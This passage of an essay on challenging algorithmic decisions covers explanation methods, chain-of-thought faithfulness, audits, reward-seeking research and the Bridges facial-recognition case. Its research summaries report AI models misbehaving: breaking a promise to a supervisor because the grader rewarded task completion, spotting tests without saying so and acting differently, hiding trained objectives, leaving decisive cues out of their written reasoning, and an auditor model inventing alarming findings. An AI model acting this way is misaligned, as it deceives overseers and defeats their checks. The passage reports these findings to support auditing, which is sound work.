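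*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, a controlled experiment from November 2026, separates real changes in explanations from noise. It used a fixed model trained on census data and replaced people's exact ages with a few representative values. The predicted class changed for only 0.8–5.8% of people. But 45–94% of people kept the same class and got a large change in their SHAP explanation, depending on how coarse the age groups were. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when rerun on the same case, and in four of six conditions, replacing the ages changed its explanations no more than rerunning it did. A change in SHAP values is not necessarily an error, since the model's underlying score can change without changing the predicted class. Still, an applicant could receive a different explanation of the same decision because a programmer rounded her age.

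Explanations can also vary with the choice of model, even when the decisions do not. Suppose the agency replaced its tiny model with one that starts from zero and adds 20 points for self-employment and 30 for a recent move. Only people with both would score above 45%, so the agency would flag exactly the same applicants. For a model that simply adds up its inputs, the SHAP value of input *j* is

φ*ⱼ* = *wⱼ*(*xⱼ* − E[*Xⱼ*])

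where *wⱼ* is the weight, *xⱼ* the applicant's value and E[*Xⱼ*] the average value. This gives 10 points to self-employment and 15 to the move, which reverses their order.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often SHAP ranks the inputs differently for models that make the same predictions, using 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the correlation between the two models' rankings was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but models built from decision trees often disagreed with models that add up weighted inputs. SHAP may have described both models correctly, because two models can reach the same predictions in different ways. But if a rejected borrower is told that her age mattered most, that explanation reflects the lender's choice of model and may not explain why lending to her would be risky.

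A more basic worry is that a method may produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had used a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results in AI, where several kinds of method have produced plausible explanations of untrained neural networks with random settings. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. An agency could start by running its explanation software on an untrained model, and distrust the software if the results looked as convincing as those for the trained model.

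People can also manipulate explanations, so a reassuring one is weak evidence if it comes only from the organisation under scrutiny.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to avoid these difficulties. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers look for indirect signs of faithfulness.

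In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' answers depended on their stated reasoning. They added mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after a crucial step is corrupted, the answer probably did not depend on that step. The results varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

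Later experiments add a cue to the model's input instead. Suppose the agency has a language model read applicants' letters and recommend whom to investigate. A tester adds a note to 1,000 files saying that a colleague suspects the applicant. If the note changes 100 recommendations and the model's written reasoning mentions it in 60 of those cases, the other 40 explanations leave out something that changed the recommendation. An applicant who received one of those 40 explanations would argue against the stated reasons without knowing about the note.

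*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a test of this kind with multiple-choice exam questions. The three reasoning models, which developers had trained to work through problems at length, described the influence of a cue much more reliably than any of the ordinary language models tested. Developers often train language models to score well with a reward model, which rates how good a response looks. Another experiment in the paper suggested that the difference may arise because this training makes the written reasoning less faithful.

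The test is narrow, as Chua and Evans acknowledge. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that the cues all relied on a model's tendency to agree with the user. Testers can also check only for influences they thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in ordinary use, such as a model that gives the same answer to two logically opposed questions, with a different argument for each. Reasoning models did better here too, but their explanations were still not entirely faithful.

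Results since then are less encouraging. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The favourable results of early 2025 may therefore not apply to the models an agency can buy now. A model's written reasoning can also omit the factor that decided its answer, even if everything it writes is true.

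### Looking inside the model

If the text a model writes is unreliable, researchers can try to read its internal activity. Lindsey reports that translating this activity into ordinary language is proving tractable, unlike fully explaining a model's mechanisms, which was the earlier goal of Anthropic's team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change a year earlier at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to more immediate practical problems.

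*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the new translation methods. While a language model processes text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers. The researchers train one copy of the model to turn this list into a written description and another copy to reconstruct the list from that description alone. If the description omits something important, the reconstruction is less accurate, so training pushes the first copy to write more informative descriptions.

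Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without writing this in its answer, and other methods supported the finding. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth, so a phrase might help the second copy recover the numbers and still mislead a human reader. Lindsey writes that such tools now underlie monitors that Anthropic uses in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

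These tools can also reveal traits that the model has inferred about a user from context, such as gender or occupation. An applicant worried about discrimination would need more evidence, because a model may infer her gender from a letter without it affecting the recommendation. To find out whether her gender had an effect, someone would have to change that information, in the letter or inside the model, and see whether the recommendation changed.

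Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that people can now understand most neurons in even very large models. He re-examined a famous neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both cats and cars. Many researchers had taken it as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together, but Cammarata thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He calls his view a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models.

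Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, an applicant would need to know how a great many of them combined to produce her result.

### What a regulator can do with a partial explanation

A partial explanation may still be enough for someone with a narrower question. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyses a regulator that oversees a lender. The lender wants the most accurate credit scores, while the regulator also cares about something else, such as equal access to credit, and cannot fully understand a complex model.

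The regulator can either allow only simple models, which it can fully understand and therefore fully control, or allow a complex model and inspect a summary that approximates the model's scores as a weighted sum of a few variables. In the second case, the regulator sets the weights in the summary, and the lender complies but does as it likes with everything the summary leaves out.

Let *f*ᴸ be the lender's preferred scores, *f*ᴿ the regulator's, and *x* the variables in the summary. If the two want different scores for the same borrowers, the complex model is better for the regulator when

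min E[(*f*ᴸ − *f*ᴿ − *β*·*x*)²] < min E[(*f*ᴿ − *β*·*x*)²]

where each side uses the weights *β* that make it as small as possible. The left side is the part of their disagreement that the summary cannot capture. The right side is the accuracy that the regulator would lose by insisting on a simple model with the same variables.

Suppose that scores depend on past defaults, which the lender and the regulator treat in the same way, and on whether a borrower has a credit line secured on her home, as 30% do. The lender would add 0.20 to the score for a credit line, and the regulator would add 0.15. If the summary covers only past defaults and the lender is left unrestricted, the regulator's loss is 0.05² × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.0005. With a simple model that ignored credit lines, the loss would be 0.15² × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.0047, which is nine times as much.

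If the regulator thinks credit lines are dangerous in a recession and would subtract 0.05, the simple model is better. Ignoring credit lines then causes a loss of only 0.0005, compared with about 0.0131 from leaving the lender free. Full transparency is a good choice when the disagreement is large and hard to see, but the worse choice when it is small or easy to summarise.

The example also shows why the regulator should target its audit at the disagreement. A general-purpose summary includes the variables that account for most of the variation in scores, which might be past defaults, where there is nothing to correct. If the summary instead includes the variables that best capture the disagreement, in this case credit lines, the regulator can set their weight and remove the disagreement.

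Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files, using boosted decision trees with 518 variables and summaries with five variables. They assumed that the lender approves anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%, and that the regulator wants similar scores for ethnic minority and majority applicants.

| Model | Approval rate, majority minus minority (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
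|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

With either a general or a targeted summary, the complex model was more accurate and more equal than the simple models. Most of the improvement came from having any summary, and targeting nearly closed the remaining gap but slightly reduced accuracy. Targeting helped much less in a second test, where the regulator worried about a downturn. The error in bad times was 0.1555 with a targeted summary and 0.1564 with a general one, compared with 0.1752 for the regulator's preferred simple model.

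The simple models here were weighted sums of only five variables, and a better interpretable model might have closed much of the accuracy gap, so the result does not refute Rudin's case for interpretable models. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does and that the lender's summary is honest. Most importantly, a regulator can target an audit only if it already suspects what is wrong.

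A regulator could wait for the results and penalise bad ones, but defaults in this study took up to two years to appear, and a lender with many defaults may have been unlucky. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes between checks before training, after training but before use, and after use begins. A summary of the model allows a check at the second stage, before anyone has been refused a loan.

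### Looking for a forbidden factor

If the city banned the use of postcodes, the benefit agency could use the same approach to enforce the ban. If an auditor changes only the postcode on a single form and the score changes, this proves that the model uses postcodes.

It is much harder to prove that a model does not use a forbidden factor. In the tiny model, a recent move never changes the score of an employed applicant, so an auditor who tested only employed people would wrongly conclude that the model does not use recent moves. She would have to test many kinds of applicant and look for inputs that stand in for the postcode, such as rent combined with household size.

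An explanation helps an applicant most if it reveals a mistake in her data, which she can ask the agency to correct. If it accurately reports that self-employment and a recent move raised her score, she has nothing to correct. She can only argue that these facts should not count against her, and the agency will have to answer by referring to its goal, data or results.

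## Challenging a system through its goal

An applicant who can't see inside the agency's model can still challenge its goal. She can ask whether the stated goal is defensible, whether the training target represents that goal, and whether the model learned what the agency trained it to do. A system can fail any one of these tests and pass the others. The tests also need different evidence. Anyone who reads a published goal can dispute it, but finding out what a model has learned may take a team of specialists with access to its training data.

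### Whether the stated goal is defensible

Imagining a system that achieves its goal perfectly helps separate objections to the goal from objections to mistakes. Suppose the agency's stated goal is to recover overpayments, and its model flags every overpaid applicant and nobody else. Nobody is investigated needlessly any more, but if 100 of the 400 irregularities are underpayments, the agency still leaves 100 people without money it owes them. A more accurate model won't help them.

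The agency could adopt the broader goal of paying everyone the right amount, but value transparency requires this to be its real goal. Critics can check whether the agency acts accordingly by examining budget papers, staff targets and internal emails. A different goal seems likely if managers set investigators a quota for money recovered, or if the agency claims its money back within days but takes months to repay applicants.

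Some goals are too vague to challenge. An agency that wants to "protect the integrity of the benefit system" could defend almost any training target, and nobody could show that it had failed. Other goals are precise but may be impossible to achieve. Some critics say this of any attempt to predict what a particular person will do. Even a good goal does not justify every way of pursuing it. If a confusing question on the form causes most of the irregularities, the agency could rewrite the question and investigate far fewer people.

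### Health costs and health needs

The best-known example of a target that did not match its goal comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a nurse who coordinates their treatment. Places are limited, so many organisations use an algorithm to find the patients with the greatest needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). According to *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*, that algorithm is used to manage chronic illness for more than 70 million people in the United States.

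The algorithm was trained to predict how much a patient's care would cost. This choice had some logic, because sicker people usually cost more to treat. *Digital health promotion* points out that financial data are also easier to obtain than data on health needs.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital, along with their diagnoses, test results and costs. The algorithm's makers had trained it to predict cost, and Black and white patients with the same score did go on to cost about the same. But the Black patients were sicker. At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients had less access to care, and they cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients.

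A more accurate algorithm would not have solved this problem. Suppose one group's care costs 20% less than another's at every level of illness. Even if the algorithm predicted cost perfectly, a member of that group would have to be 25% sicker to reach the same score, since 1/0.8 = 1.25.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same records, changing only the target. Black patients' share of the highest-risk group nearly doubled, from 14.1% when the target was total cost to 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. In a separate test, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%, a rise that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized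 Health Care Service* wrongly attributes to replacing the target.

To find the problem, the researchers needed the patients' scores, their race and a measure of health that did not depend on cost. They did not need to know how the algorithm calculated the scores. A full account of the calculation might have shown only that low past spending reduced the score, as anyone would expect of a model that predicts costs. An individual patient could not have found the pattern in her own file, and she has no access to this data for other patients. But if the hospital had published the target, as translation transparency requires, an expert on unequal access to care could have suspected the problem before anyone ran the comparison.

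The fault also depended on what the programme was for. If its stated goal had been to save money, cost would have been a more reasonable target. Critics would then have had to object to the goal itself, by arguing that a hospital should not distribute nursing care according to expected savings.

The manufacturer found the same pattern in its own national data. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. With this target, Black patients' excess illness relative to other patients with the same scores fell by 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) calls the corrected algorithm much fairer and more accurate, but cautions that the study covers one algorithm at one medical centre and its findings may not apply to others.

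Research has since moved from documenting cases like this one to defining and measuring fairness, according to *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*. One common measure, equalized odds, requires equal rates of true and false positives across groups. An auditor who applied it here but measured errors against recorded costs could have missed the fault, because a model that predicted costs perfectly would make no such errors for any group. Auditors have to measure errors against the system's goal, or at least against something closer to it than the training target.

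### Irregularities and fraud

The benefit check has a similar weakness if the agency describes it as a way to catch fraud. It was trained to predict whether an investigator found an irregularity. Suppose the 240 correct flags consist of 60 underpayments, 150 overpayments caused by honest mistakes, and 30 overpayments caused by deliberate false statements. Then 60% of the 400 people flagged have an irregularity, but only 7.5% have committed fraud.

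The agency could repeat Obermeyer's comparison by looking at groups with equal scores. Take 100 employed and 100 self-employed applicants, all with a score of 60%, and suppose that investigators find 60 irregularities in each group, so the model has predicted irregularities, its target, equally well for both. But if 12 of the employed applicants and three of the self-employed made deliberate false statements, the same score overstates the risk of fraud much more for the self-employed. They may have more figures to report each month, and so more chances to make a mistake.

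Whether an investigator finds an irregularity depends partly on the investigator. Someone who spends a day on a file will find more than someone who spends an hour, so the records may reflect where officials looked hardest.

Training the model on proven fraud instead would be difficult because there are few such cases and officials can disagree about what a person intended. Alternatively, the agency could keep the current target and change its goal and conduct to match. It could treat a flag as a sign of a possible mistake and send the applicant a letter asking them to check two figures. The score may be good enough to justify that letter, even though it cannot justify an interview under caution.

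### How a system can learn a different goal

A system may not learn to pursue even a well-chosen target. Training adjusts a model according to its outputs on the training cases, so it cannot favour the intended strategy over another that produces the same outputs on all of them. For example, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. A model for detecting pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the image.

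The benefit model could fail in the same way. If one district office handled most of the past irregularities, the model might learn to rely on that office's code. It would then perform well on past cases but badly once the city reorganised its offices.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem in simple mazes. They trained agents, which were small neural networks, using reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high reward. Each agent was rewarded for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. This training does not settle whether the agent should look for red things or for crosses, so they put two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair.

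The choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score *s* for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent would choose object A over object B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(B) − *s*(A)))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the other pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, although the reward favoured neither. After a second stage of training with a different object, agents often kept their preferences from the first stage, and reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably.

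These were small networks in a toy setting, but developers also train large language models in several stages. If early goals persist in those models too, a buyer would need to know about the earlier stages, as well as the last training target, to understand what a model has learned. Brown and Young also offer some hope, because they could predict much of their agents' behaviour in new mazes from the training history alone.

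### Models that seek a high score

With language models, researchers worry particularly about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. A model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, even when its users or developers want something else. Ordinary tests can't detect this behavior, called reward-seeking, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

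Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore made them want different things. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on a set with the two preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

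gap = R(grader wants *f*, developer wants the opposite) − R(developer wants *f*, grader wants the opposite)

where *R* is how often the model does *f*. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader, and a negative one that it tends to side with the developer. Varying only the grader's preference would have been ambiguous, since a model might infer that whatever the grader rewards is also what users want.

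Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, but it often failed for a model trained to please users.

They then studied four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly at later stages on neutral matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Its choices changed much less in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

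In another task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader wanted the task finished changed little. The belief that the grader wanted honesty almost stopped the deception. The documents behind the 87% figure also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but this made little difference.

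The evidence is limited to one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the extra training may have changed more than the model's beliefs about the grader. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a December 2026 blog post by vigji, reports trying the method on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and not finding the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that a model does not seek reward or that the documents did not change its beliefs enough.

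Researchers are also trying to predict when reward-seeking will appear. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes it more likely. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, while a rule suited to one task, such as always using a certain kind of loop, earns nothing on most others. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It also predicts that varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, if total computing stays the same.

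### Searching for a hidden objective

Højmark and colleagues knew what they were looking for, but an auditor often does not. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditing without that knowledge in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit invented biases of reward models and to conceal that objective. One invented bias was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

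Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and they used a mixture of interpretability tools, probing questions and searches through the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies. An applicant, or the city agency if it rents a model from a supplier, would usually be in the fourth team's position.

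Four teams are too few to show which kind of access made the difference. *AuditBench* is a larger test of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model repeatedly, making ten guesses each time, and succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write many different openings for the target model to complete, raised this to 58.0%.

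Tools for reading the models' internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools, and sometimes worse than ordinary conversation. The investigator had no access to the training data, so these results fit the possibility that the data was the more important advantage for Marks's successful teams.

Some behaviours were hard to find because they appeared only in particular circumstances. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, so an investigator who never claimed to work at Anthropic would have seen nothing wrong.

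A clean audit can be weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. For the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate was 22.2%. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10% chance that its supplier's model has a hidden objective. If an audit with this success rate finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8%. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours they studied through narrow training, and they warn that behaviours that arise more diffusely may be even harder to find.

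Automated auditors may improve, but they can also learn the wrong goal. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) at first rewarded an AI auditor for producing concerning findings or for identifying planted behaviours. It learned to manufacture alarming results and to state conclusions it had not established. They got better results when a judge compared pairs of investigations, and they kept false alarms rare by also training the auditor on models with nothing to find. After this training, a small model matched a much larger one at auditing.

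### What published specifications allow people to challenge

AI companies also publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic overhauled the "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026) reported that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list.

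Outsiders can dispute the content of these documents. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi asks how and when Anthropic will amend its constitution. Outsiders could not press that question if the company had kept the document private.

Outsiders can also compare a document with what a model does. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that an earlier version of the Spec was meant to cover every reason OpenAI wanted its models to refuse a request. A user who finds a refusal outside those reasons has therefore found either a gap in the document or behaviour that OpenAI did not intend. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* says that Claude's behaviour may not always match the ideals it describes. In it, Anthropic promises to be open about the differences, for example in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. If Anthropic knew of a serious difference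 and left it out, critics could hold the company to that promise.

None of this shows what a model has learned. In an example Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late version of o3 wrote in its reasoning that OpenAI's leadership regards a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would only check whether the code passed its tests, and broke its promise. The leadership's preference was fictional, but the example shows that a model can state its developer's wishes accurately and still act against them. Asking a model about its principles may therefore test little more than whether it remembers them.

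A specification for a general-purpose model also does not cover the deployer's choices. If the city agency used such a model to read applicants' letters, an applicant could not learn from the supplier's document whether the agency should be looking for irregularities or how it defines them. She would need a statement from the agency.

### Whether only behaviour matters

A sceptic may reply that learned goals are irrelevant because a "goal" is just a convenient summary of what a system does. On this view, people should judge the system by its behaviour, whatever produces it.

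Much of this is right. Højmark and colleagues also measured behaviour, and did not need to settle whether a model wants anything. They looked at what it would do if its beliefs about the grader changed, which ordinary tests leave out. The disagreement is therefore about how far people can generalise from observed behaviour.

If the agency draws 1,000 tests at random from the cases a system will meet in use, and the system passes them all, the agency can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, because the upper limit is roughly 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure. But the calculation fails if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. In another of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 treated an explicit conflict between a grader and users as a test, and wrote the code that the users would prefer. A thousand such results would be little evidence of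 how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

The sceptic has a good case when it comes to the benefit check's scoring model. The model only assigns scores, it cannot recognise a test, and next month's applications will probably resemble last month's. If it has learned to rely on an office code, its results will get worse when the offices change, and an agency that monitors those results will notice, although only after investigating some people needlessly. The sceptic's case is much weaker if the agency has a language model read letters, request documents and close files by itself. The agency would then have to rely on the model in cases that nobody checks, with no observed behaviour from those cases to judge it by.

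## Challenging a system through its training data

An applicant who can't find out what a model has learned can still ask what data it was trained on. People can read a form, a case note or a list of sources even if they can't follow the calculation that a computer fitted to those records. Some objections to the data also hold no matter how accurate the model is.

### What to ask about the data

Suppose the city agency trains its model partly on hospital visit records. These might predict irregularities quite well, because illness disrupts people's work and income. But patients gave that information to get treatment, and data protection law commonly stops organisations from reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose. The agency can't answer this objection by pointing to its error rates.

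Lawful data can still be unsuitable for the task. If the city changed its rules on housing costs last year, older cases contain "irregularities" that would no longer count as such. Records from a city with few seasonal workers may be of little use in a city with many. An applicant can also ask who is missing from the data. The public SNAP files, for example, exclude ineligible households.

Errors in the labels, the recorded answers that a model learns to predict, matter most when they are more common in one group than another. Suppose 30% of employed applicants and 30% of self-employed ones have an irregularity. If auditors overlook one irregularity in ten in both groups, the recorded rate is 27% for each, and the model still treats the groups alike. If they overlook four in ten among the self-employed, whose accounts are harder to check, the recorded rate for that group is only 18%. The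 model will then underestimate the risk for self-employed applicants, and the agency will send too many investigators to employed ones. The agency could check for this by having a second auditor re-examine a sample of cases from each group.

The applicant should also ask whose decisions determined which cases have a recorded answer at all.

### How selective records hide errors

SNAP auditors draw households at random, so their records include people nobody suspected. An agency without such audits may have to rely on the files its staff chose to investigate.

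Suppose the city has two districts, North and South, each with 1,000 applications, 200 of which have an irregularity. Before the agency had a model, more of its investigators worked in North, so they checked 300 applications there and 100 in South, picking at random within each district. They found 60 irregularities in North and 20 in South. If the agency treats every unchecked application as being in order, it will calculate an irregularity rate of 6% in North and 2% in South, although the true rate is 20% in both.

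A model trained on these records will rate North as three times as risky. If the applicants differ little in other ways, the 400 highest scores will all be in North. The agency will investigate those 400 people, find about 80 irregularities in North and none in South, and add the results to its training data. These results will tilt the next model even further against selecting people in South, and the agency's figures will seem to confirm that the first model was right.

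Leaving out the unchecked applications solves the problem in this example, since investigators found irregularities in 20% of the files they checked in each district. This works only because they chose files at random within each district. Caseworkers usually check a file because something looks odd. Suppose they check self-employed applicants only when the accounts look wrong, and 60% of those files contain an irregularity. A model trained on those files may assign a 60% risk to self-employed applicants whose accounts look fine, unless its inputs include whatever made the caseworkers suspicious.

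Selective records also distort the agency's view of its own errors. If it investigates only the applications its model flags, it will have no record of the irregularities the model misses, and the model will appear to have found them all. London's approach requires random checks of unflagged applications, which would correct this and give the next model some data on people the current one does not flag.

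### The Bridges case

British judges dealt with both secret training data and selective records in a case about police cameras. From May 2017 to April 2019, South Wales Police tried out live facial recognition on about 50 occasions at large public events. Software called NeoFace Watch compared the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people, and alerted an officer when two faces were similar enough. If the officer agreed that they matched, colleagues nearby might stop the person. The police may have scanned around 500,000 faces, almost all belonging to people they had no interest in.

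Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said that the cameras had caught him on a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition three months later. He lost his case in 2019, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). One concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to consider how their policies may affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups.

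Anil Jain, a computer scientist, gave evidence that the accuracy of such software depends heavily on the faces used to train it. If some groups are under-represented, it may produce more false alarms for them or miss more true matches. He said the police would need to know at least how many men, women and people of different races were in the training data to check for bias. A manager from the supplier replied that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not release the exact make-up, scale or sources, because they were commercially sensitive. Jain answered that these assurances were not enough to rule out bias.

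The lower court had rejected the equality claim mainly because nobody had firm evidence that this software was biased. The Court of Appeal said this "put the cart before the horse". The duty exists to stop an authority from overlooking something it ought to know, so the authority must take reasonable steps to find out. The lower court had also relied on the officer who checked each match. The appeal judges replied that people make mistakes too, especially when identifying strangers, and that having an officer check matches did not resolve the complaint that the police had never looked for bias.

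The police also offered statistics. A constable had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. About 98% of the people in each group were white north Europeans, and he concluded that he had seen no bias. (He drew the same conclusion about gender, although 82% of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men. Many of the false alerts for women came from two people on the watchlist whose faces were unusually easy to confuse with others.)

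The judges saw that these figures could not settle the matter, because nobody knew the race or sex of the people who had walked past without setting off an alert. About three of the 208 false alerts involved people who were not white north Europeans. Suppose 100,000 people passed the cameras. If 500 of them came from other ethnic groups, those people were about three times as likely as white people to trigger a false alert. If 10,000 did, they were only about an eighth as likely. The police could not recover the missing information because, to protect privacy, they deleted the data of anyone who did not match.

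The court found a breach because the police had never tried to satisfy themselves, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software had no unacceptable bias. It did not decide whether the software was biased or which expert was right. The maker's wish for confidentiality might be understandable, but the police could not delegate their duty. The court declared that they had failed to comply with it, and that their use of the system had also breached privacy and data protection law.

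Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the underlying problem as deciding who must test an algorithm and prove whether it discriminates. Bridges could not have proved bias without data that the maker kept secret, but he did not need to, because the equality duty required the police to investigate. If the benefit agency were a British public body, it could not answer an applicant by saying that its supplier refuses to discuss the training data.

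The duty governs only how an authority reaches a decision, and leaves the authority to decide how much weight to give what it finds. An authority that tested its model, found a disparity and considered it rigorously might satisfy the duty and keep using the model, although other discrimination law could still prevent this.

### What later tests of police software found

Since the ruling, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, has tested several police systems. Its testers run the software on people whose identities they know, so they can count both the people it misses and those it wrongly flags. They do not need the makers' training data to do this.

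Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* describes tests for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. The results depended on the threshold, the similarity score at which the software reports a match. According to MCTD, a research centre at Cambridge, differences by race, age and gender in the live system's false alerts were not statistically significant at thresholds of 0.6 or above. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that a National Physical Laboratory scientist told MPs the system was biased against Black people at low thresholds, though he believed the police had not used them.

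Another system did much worse in tests. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) covers the software that police use to compare a suspect's picture with photographs in the Police National Database. At a lower setting, the software produced false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

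Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for more than a year. A higher threshold had greatly reduced it, but police forces complained that searches produced fewer useful results and got the change reversed. The data protection regulator, the ICO, met regularly with the Home Office and the police but learned of the bias only a week before commenting on it in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Testing can therefore reveal bias without access to the training data, but it does little to protect the public if officials keep the results to themselves.

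Essex Police commissioned two studies of its live facial recognition system. A Cambridge study found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people on a watchlist than people from other ethnic groups, as Computer Weekly reported in 2026. A Black person on the watchlist is therefore more likely to be stopped than a white person on it. The National Physical Laboratory found that the system recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men at a threshold of 55, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. The laboratory did not consider this gap statistically significant.

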